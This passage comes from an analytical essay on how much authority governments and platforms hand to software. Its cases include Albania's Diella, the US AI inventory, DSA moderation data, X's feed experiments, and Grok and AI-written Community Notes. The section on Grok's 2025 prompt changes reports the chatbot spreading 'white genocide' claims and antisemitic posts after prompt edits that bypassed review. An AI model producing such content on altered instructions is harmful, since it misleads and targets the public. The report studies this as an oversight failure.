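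If they are true, they reveal a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible AI minister. Suppose an official wants a friend's company to win a contract for 500 laptops, and adds a requirement to the tender for a certificate that only this company holds. A system that scores every bid perfectly against the criteria will pick the friend's company. It also would not detect a threatening visit to a competitor. Software might help by flagging that the same few firms keep winning, but only if the people who receive that warning are willing to act on it.

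AKSHI itself has survived the scandal. A draft law presented in November 2026 would have it develop and maintain a new platform where citizens could follow public projects and complaints, according to Tv Klan's *Qeveria, platformë të re transparence, akses privat në të dhënat shtetërore*. That May, the government had also presented Albanian Digital Solutions, a state-owned company meant to build systems so that the state does not always have to hire private firms.

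*Gjithçka në duart e AKSHI-t* (2026) reports an OECD finding that Albania has the most centralised digital public services in the Western Balkans, with the agency AKSHI controlling most of their development and operation. About 95% of central government services were fully online at the end of 2025. Studying AKSHI would reveal more about who has power over Albania's automated services than studying Diella would.

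### What Diella has done since its appointment

Diella's documented work is still mostly help-desk work. By September 2025, the government had counted 972,000 interactions with it and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal, according to JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that the totals had passed 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents by November 2026.

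These numbers show that people use the service, but issuing a certificate to someone entitled to it involves little discretion. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella is "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", as quoted in Savage Minds' opinion article *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*.

AI's role in Albania's procurement is still largely a plan. In May 2026, Rama said Albania was the first country to try to use AI for the whole process, while others used it for parts (Cuka 2026, *Rama për "Albanian Digital Solutions"*). According to an undated MIA notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, probably 2027.

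On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised procurement model and announced a second AI system, Gjoni. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) describes Gjoni as a virtual assistant. According to *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect the same papers for every bid. These are supporting tasks, although a risk analysis could easily influence who wins.

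Rama also backed away from part of his original idea. He said that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand (*After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). The government had said in 2025 that people would oversee Diella (Euronews, 2025), but a right for bidders to inspect the file is more specific and probably more useful, because a losing company has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

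Robodebt had no title but a lot of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Diella has a title and no formal authority, but it could still acquire real authority if Albanian officials come to approve whatever bidder it marks as low-risk. The officials would still be responsible under the court's principle, but they would be deciding very little. How often they override Diella would be a useful early sign of this change.

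### What the US inventory of AI uses counts

Australia and Albania are unusual cases. The best public record of how widely a large government uses AI is an annual US inventory, in which federal agencies must list their AI "use cases", the purposes for which they use or plan to use it.

Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, up about 69% from 2,133 a year earlier. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) incorrectly describes this as more than double. More than 1,800 were in operation or being piloted. Many others were still in preparation, and agencies had already retired roughly 9%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

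Some of the growth was only in what agencies reported. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to a change in reporting, not to greater use. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 51%, and other agencies may also have begun reporting more thoroughly.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community and non-public uses, such as those for national security. It also excludes research on AI that agencies don't intend to use themselves, as FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* explains. The military is a large omission. An official told Wired, according to Savage Minds, that during the 2026 war with Iran a system called Maven had raised the number of targets the US military could identify each day from fewer than 100 to more than 5,000. The system suggests strike options and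 people still take part in the decisions, but at 5,000 targets a day they have little time to study each one.

#### High-impact uses

The inventory's "high-impact" label comes closest to measuring authority. Under 2025 White House guidance, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Similarly, the European court in the SCHUFA case considered whether a lender draws strongly on a credit score. Agencies must follow minimum risk management practices for high-impact uses.

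The Department of Veterans Affairs listed more than 200 high-impact uses out of 367 in total, far more than any other agency. But agencies vary widely in how many they disclose, so the department may apply the label more readily.

The boundary is also open to dispute. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That advice is reasonable if recruiters form their own view of each applicant. But if they read only the applications the software ranks highest, the software has in practice rejected the rest.

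Neither the total nor the high-impact label shows how much authority an agency has delegated. A chatbot that summarises meetings and a program like Robodebt would each count as one use. The totals don't show how many decisions each system affects, how many take effect without human judgement, or how often staff override the output.

The Netherlands goes a little further. In its public algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, it asks public bodies to describe how people intervene in the use of each algorithm. These descriptions are much less informative than override rates, but they give journalists and citizens something to check.

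### What the software does in American agencies

Individual American programs show more clearly what delegation involves. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is around 9,000 claims a day per investigator. The agency runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious bills, and lawyers and investigators then spend hours on the riskiest cases.

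People therefore make the serious accusations, but software chooses which claims they review. Nobody could sensibly review 9,000 claims a day, so the realistic alternatives to the models are random checks or simpler rules. The tax service also uses models to prioritise returns for audit.

The average time for handling a benefit claim at Veterans Affairs fell from 141 days to 81, partly because of software that helps staff prepare decisions. The department reports that it gets 94% of individual issues right but only 83% of whole claims. A claim often contains several issues, such as a knee injury and hearing loss. If it has three and errors occur independently, the chance of getting all three right is 0.94³, or about 83%. The reported figures cover the department's decisions as a whole, so they don't show whether the software or the staff made the mistakes, or whether accuracy was any better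 before.

Full automation can also help people. Savage Minds reports that Estonia often pays benefits such as parental support without waiting for parents to apply. Nobody needs to judge each case if the state already knows that a child has been born and the rules are simple. Parents don't have to prove anything, whereas Robodebt's recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. A mistake could still leave a family without money, but the family could then apply or complain.

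### Plans, staff cuts and human review

Governments have announced more delegation than they have carried out. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said in April 2026 that it planned to automate 1 million hours of work a year, according to Savage Minds. At 2,000 hours a year per person, that is the work of about 500 full-time employees. Albania plans to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise sessions the members had missed and suggest responses in debates. Neither announcement is evidence that the systems can do the work well.

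When the General Services Administration announced its plan, it had lost nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. Such an agency may have to use software to replace people who have already left, and it may have nobody to check the output. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

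That is one official's view of one department, but a government could plausibly give up authority this way without deciding to, because a rule that requires human review is of little use if the agency cannot pay the reviewers.

Staff cuts also make delegation harder to reverse. FedTech reports that the American tax service had 126 AI uses in operation in 2025 but lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The service would need people like them, or enough experienced inspectors, to replace a model that picks the wrong returns to audit.

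## Information: how platforms remove and rank posts

About a quarter of American adults say that social media is their main source of news, according to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). What they see there depends on whether a post stays up and how many people it is shown to, and platforms have largely automated both decisions. Software can make these decisions without establishing whether the post is true, whereas the chatbots that some users now ask to check facts have to judge whether a claim is true.

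### From a classifier score to a removal

A platform first writes rules about what users may post. Its staff label example posts as breaking a rule or not, and developers use these to train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a new post is to break that rule. The platform then decides what to do with a post at each level of probability.

Suppose a platform sets two thresholds for hate speech, at 95% and 70%. The software removes a post that scores 97%, sends one that scores 80% to a human reviewer, and takes no action on one that scores 40% unless a user reports it. The first and third decisions are fully automated, but only the first appears in statistics on removals.

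The choice of threshold is a tradeoff between missing violations and removing innocent posts. Suppose 1,000 posts out of 100,000 break the rule. With a high threshold, the software might remove 600 posts, 570 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is then 95%, and its recall, the share of violations it catches, is 57%. With a lower threshold, it might remove 1,000 posts, 800 of them correctly, making both precision and recall 80%. The lower threshold catches 230 more violations but removes 170 more innocent posts. Someone at the company has to decide whether that is a good trade, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

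The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says automated systems may misinterpret satire, condemnation and attempts to raise awareness. Such posts are harder to classify because their meaning depends on context. For example, a post that quotes a slur to condemn it contains the same slur as a post that uses it to insult someone.

### What the Transparency Database counts

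The best public record of these decisions comes from the EU. Its Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons, which explains the decision and identifies the law or company rule behind it. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023.

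Each statement follows a form with 35 fields, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains. The platform must choose one of 17 categories of violation, three of which are catch-alls. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but doesn't define that standard, and most statements cite only a breach of the platform's terms. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes two fields that matter more for control, one recording whether software detected the post and the other whether the decision was automated.

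In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day, in which 367 platforms explained their content moderation decisions. The platforms had marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

Many of these decisions did not involve news or opinions. Two of the three most common violations concerned unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent developer's breakdown of the database, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. A platform may file 10,000 statements when a shoe shop leaves its address off 10,000 listings, but might file only one for suspending a newspaper's account.

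Spam can dominate a platform's own statistics in the same way. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam and 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. One large spam campaign could shift the total more than any change in how Meta treats hate speech.

#### How the largest social media platforms compare

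*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table covers five of these platforms. The precision and recall figures come from the companies' separate transparency reports and describe their automated systems.

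| Platform | Statements | Automation, as marked in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | No decisions fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated, without automated detection | 96% | 93% |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | No decisions fully automated | 97% | 73% |
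| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | 99.8% | 99% |

The companies' own transparency reports contradict much of the table, which, taken literally, shows TikTok moderating almost entirely by software and X almost entirely by hand. In those reports, Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation, and Pinterest reports very high levels of fully automated decisions. X marked practically all its decisions as manual but also recorded making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

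The counts are also hard to compare. Pinterest filed about two statements for each of its monthly users in the EU, while X filed about one for every 300. X submits only decisions about illegal content to the database, leaving out the nearly 21 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative to enforce its rules. About 94% of YouTube's statements concerned advertisements. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content, but fewer than 200,000 of them appear in the database.

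TikTok's figures are the most useful because the sources for them roughly agree. In its report for the same half-year, TikTok said it had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights. Drecksler (2026) reports in an e-commerce newsletter that the share was 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026. By then, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

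TikTok could probably have people check these removals. At 30 seconds each, checking 98 million automated removals would take about 815,000 hours over six months, or roughly 900 full-time jobs. Long videos and difficult languages would add to the time, but a company of TikTok's size could easily hire enough reviewers.

Platforms as big as Facebook and Instagram can't go back to having employees search for violations by hand. Their users produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items every quarter, and reading 200 billion of them at ten seconds each would require more than a million full-time staff. The platforms can, however, rely more on users to report what they see.

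### How often the decisions are wrong

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates this from samples and counts a removal as correct if the post broke Meta's own rules, whether or not those rules are reasonable. These global figures cover decisions by both software and reviewers, so they can differ from the European ones in the table.

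In late 2025 a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

Unlike precision, recall measures the share of violations that a system catches. Facebook's reported recall of 52% implies that its software missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content alongside an accuracy of 99%. Both can be true because violations are rare. If 1% of posts broke the rules, a classifier that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. But a recall of 0.15% would make the system nearly useless, so YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

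#### What happens on appeal

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

That is consistent with an error rate of around 9%, because people are more likely to appeal a decision they know is wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users appeal and only a tenth of the others do, the platform will receive 136 appeals and should grant 45, or 33%.

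Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), one of the largest sources of data, covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre could examine the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. The overturn rate was 70% when users had reported hate speech and the platform had done nothing.

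These are again disputes that users chose to bring, so the percentages can't be applied to all moderation. The other 72% of the centre's decisions are more worrying. It made them by default in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions and could review fewer than 150. Its rulings aren't binding, so a suspended user, like a deactivated Uber driver, may win the dispute and still not get the account back. Platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed the rulings.

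### Meta's policy change of January 2025

A policy change at Meta in January 2025 suggests that the company still controls the algorithms that moderate Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta's filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that the company would usually wait for users to report lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes his statement that Meta would also tune the filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

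According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing a post.

The effect was visible within three months. Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the hateful content figure was Facebook's lowest since 2018.

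Meta also said that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The digital-rights group SMEX objected that a company will make fewer wrongful removals if it removes less. For example, if 15% of a million removals are wrong, halving the number of removals cuts the mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000, even if the system is no better at recognising violations. Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges that the number of mistakes depends on the number of removals.

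Some evidence suggests that accuracy improved too. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, compared with 8% or 9% in 2026. The earlier estimate excluded large spam attacks, so the two may not be fully comparable. But Meta also estimated that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content to 0.07–0.08%, and that violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. It attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

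This episode is strong evidence that Meta sets the goal and can change it quickly. It also shows a weakness in Meta's control, because the company let its systems remove millions of posts each day, and an audit only later established which systems it should turn off. Meta said the systems had "grown increasingly complex".

Meta is now handing more of the work to software. It uses large language models to take posts out of the review queue if they almost certainly break no rule. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to more advanced models over several years, with "less human review in areas that can be easily automated". Meta's management made this decision too, but it could leave the company with fewer people able to notice when the models make mistakes.

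#### Whose rules the software enforces

Governments can also dictate what the software blocks. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted more than 84 million items in Indonesia, where the law requires it to block gambling content. Meta's worldwide restrictions under local law fell from 84.6 million to 35 million in the next half-year as these automated blocks declined.

In Europe, platforms mostly enforce their own rules. Isalia Stieffatre, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reports a European Commission figure that 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. The figure somewhat understates the law's role, because LinkedIn and Pinterest record posts that break both the law and their own rules only as violations of their rules. Either way, companies or legislatures write the rules, and users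 have little say in them.

### From predicted engagement to a place in the feed

Most posts never come close to removal, so their fate depends on ranking. In a chronological feed, a user sees posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed usually draws on a larger pool, including posts from accounts she doesn't follow. For each post, a model predicts how likely she is to like it, reply to it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their scores:

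score = *w*₁·P(like) + *w*₂·P(reply) + *w*₃·P(share).

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry post about immigration, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, and sharing is ignored, the photo scores 0.20 and the angry post 0.34, so the angry post goes first. If a reply counts only twice as much, the photo scores 0.12 and the angry post 0.10, so the photo goes first.

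No person could choose the order of posts for millions of users, so ranking is fully automated in practice. But people choose the weights that the ranking algorithm uses, and changing one weight can reorder everybody's feed. The people who change it may not know how the new order will affect public debate. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme content.

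### Experiments on real feeds

The largest early experiments on real platforms found no such effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises two related experiments in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, didn't reduce polarisation.

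Gauthier and colleagues suspected that researchers had been testing the wrong change, because switching an algorithm off might do nothing if it has already influenced whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid American users of the platform to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

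For the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made a difference:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

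Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Among participants who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Participants newly exposed to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too.

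This could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, but it isn't proven. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and X may have changed its algorithm since 2023.

The experiment also doesn't establish who, if anyone, wanted the feed to favour conservative posts. Elon Musk, who had bought the platform the year before, is an obvious candidate, but an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. As with the petrol stations, the company may have set up its software to increase engagement and got a result that nobody had requested.

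In later experiments, researchers tested rankings they had designed themselves. One team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in users' feeds on X. Moving the posts up made users more hostile to the other party, and moving them down made users less hostile. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a large field experiment with ten main outcomes. Four aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news to improve people's knowledge. The experiment found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and time spent on the platform, but not on political knowledge.

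A platform's owner could therefore choose a ranking that divides people less, apparently without losing their attention. Users have less power. On X in 2023, they could leave the algorithmic feed with one click but would still be following the accounts it had led them to.

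## Truth: Grok and other chatbots as judges of fact

Many X users ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), whether posts are true. Since March 2025 they have been able to tag Grok in any conversation on the platform. A user who doubts a post replies "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts an answer underneath.

Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) found that the answer usually takes about a minute. That leaves no time for an employee to review it, so each verdict is fully automated, though it can still reflect choices people made earlier.

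### What goes into a verdict

Suppose a post claims that a city has closed all its public libraries. Grok was trained on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers. That training may have taught it that the city has 20 libraries, but it won't have covered what happened last week.

Grok searches X and the web, where it might find a local news report that three libraries are closed for repairs, or fifty angry posts repeating the rumour.

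Grok also follows a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation and that users normally don't see. If the operator instructed Grok to distrust news organisations, Grok might give more weight to the angry posts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) points out that an operator can give a chatbot a political slant through what it emphasises, which sources it cites and what persona it adopts.

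xAI controls the training and the prompt, but not what other people have published. This is a particular problem with breaking news. When war between Israel and Iran brought a flood of faked and recycled footage in June 2025, Grok had trouble checking it, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Better sources can help. Researchers tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that connecting a model to a database of vetted evidence is the most promising approach. Somebody then has to choose what goes into the database.

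### How often people ask

The largest count of fact-checking requests comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). Its latest version, which Wack and Warren cite, reports 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

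The habit of asking Grok to check claims seems to have lasted. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". They got 47,899 requests, which implies around 8,000 a day for those phrases alone.

*@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok, found that users often called on the chatbot as an authority to settle polarised political debates. But some users tag it insincerely, to mock the person who wrote the post.

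Grok's answers typically reached few people during its first three months on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from that period. The typical reply appeared on screen 44 times and got no likes, and 77% of the users in the sample had asked Grok only one question.

### How far Grok agrees with fact-checkers

For the latest version of their study, Renault and his co-authors hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3, an earlier model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

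The 42% figure means that Grok differs from a professional about as often as two professionals differ, not that it is wrong in 42% of cases. In an earlier round with 100 posts, Grok did worse, at 54.5% compared with 64.0% for the fact-checkers, so the result depends somewhat on the posts and on the version of Grok.

Many of the disagreements are probably matters of degree. When Renault and colleagues compared Grok with Perplexity on the same posts, the two chatbots agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third they differed less sharply, as when one verdict is "true" and the other "partly true".

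Wack and Warren found that, among the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. As a check, they had a Perplexity model judge about 600 of the requests. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two chatbots that read the same websites can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

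If the 51.4% is roughly right, Grok confirms accurate claims, which fact-checkers mostly don't do. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and usually pick ones they suspect are false, so only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". A reader who doubts an accurate report will rarely find a professional fact-check confirming it, but Grok can confirm it in a minute.

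### What changed instructions did in 2025

Three times in 2025, changes to Grok's instructions visibly altered its answers. These episodes are the best evidence on who controls it.

In February, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt early on 14 May without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement (quoted by IT-Online). It bypassed xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad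 answers around the clock. At about the same time, Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

Over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

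xAI traced this to a software update late on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use by mistake. To find the cause, its engineers removed parts of the instructions and watched how the answers changed. Willison (2025) quotes the lines they identified. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to "reply to the post just like a human". Together, these lines could lead Grok to match a hateful post with a hateful reply.

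Musk gave a slightly different explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations can be true, because a chatbot instructed to mirror its users is easier for them to provoke. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

These explanations all come from xAI, and outsiders can't fully check them. But by the company's account, a few sentences from its staff changed Grok's answers across the whole platform within hours, and the company could undo the change in less than a day, which is a high degree of revocability.

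xAI's control was also clumsy. An employee could apparently bypass the review, and nobody had foreseen what the old lines would do. Publishing the prompts was useful, but it didn't prevent the July failure, because the lines that xAI blamed had come back through another part of the code. A published prompt also reveals nothing about how the company trained the model.

### Who decides on AI-written Community Notes

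X also corrects posts through Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes and rate each other's. The platform attaches a note to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a note that only the left or only the right finds helpful stays hidden.

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose Community Notes on X. Under the design in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), only people rate the notes. By November 2025, eight bots contributed about 10% of the notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

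By June 2026, a single AI writer, run by SpaceXAI and based on Grok, was writing 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those displayed. The company's own team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), report these figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They also report that on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed a note.

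#### From candidate posts to displayed notes

The raters' formal authority is clear, but they see only the posts and drafts that remain after several models have filtered them. The table tracks the largest of the writer's four feeds of candidate posts over four weeks in June.

| Stage | Posts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Post enters the feed | 682,889 | Users, by requesting a note or asking Grok, for example |
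| Post seems worth a note | 116,649 | A model that predicts whether a note would succeed |
| System drafts a note | 76,787 | Two versions of Grok |
| System submits a note | 8,981 | Further models that reject weak drafts |
| X displays a note | 946 | Volunteers, through their ratings |

Volunteers could therefore rate AI notes on only about 1.3% of the posts in the feed. Another model then monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three of them. People can still write their own notes on any post, including those the AI skipped.

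Only about one in ten of the posts with a submitted note ended up with a displayed one. That doesn't mean the other notes were all overridden, because a note also stays hidden if too few people see and rate it. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten ratings.

#### How good the AI notes are

Volunteer raters seem to like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that posted 1,614 notes on X over three months. Raters in the political centre scored these about ten percentage points higher than human notes on the same posts. The advantage was smaller among raters on the right. X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), probably because the AI had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and attracted fewer ratings.

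SpaceXAI trains its note-writing system on what raters previously found helpful, so the system learns to produce notes that people with different politics will accept. This should usually favour neutral wording and good sources, but it could also favour false notes that raters find convincing.

A proposed note can mislead people even if X never displays it. In October 2025, one wrongly claimed that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Some users could see the proposed note, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

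#### When Grok decides on the wording

A newer format, Collaborative Notes, gives the software more influence. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them after volunteers suggested changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes and found that the system was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy.

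Here the software sets the wording with advice from volunteers, but ratings still determine whether the note appears. X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, mainly because too few volunteers took part.

#### The rule that hides confirmations

SpaceXAI writes the rules for counting users' ratings of notes, though it says that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Under one of these rules, X can display only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate. X displayed none of these notes, although raters marked them helpful 61% of the time, compared with 50% for notes that criticised a post.

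People chose this rule, and X has said it plans to change it. Until then, the volunteers can agree that a post is true, but the company's code prevents them from telling other users there.

### How many people get news from chatbots

Most people have never asked Grok anything, but a growing minority now get news from similar chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the University of Oxford. Among those under 35, it was about one in six. The institute calls this "fast rather than explosive growth", as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Press Gazette reports that use wasn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

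These figures cover people who knowingly use a chatbot for news. Search engines also place AI-written summaries above their links, so people can get an answer from a model without choosing to consult one.

#### Testing the answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested such answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The test didn't include Grok.

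The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Of the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

The headline figure is easy to misread because it includes answers that are correct but cite the wrong article. Gemini also accounts for much of it, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots use their reporting and compete with them for an audience. Even so, one in five answers had a major error, which is a poor record for a news source.

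The test followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to keep repeating the research, but it doesn't seem to have published another round. Developers have replaced their models since then, so the error rates could now be quite different.

#### Persuading people

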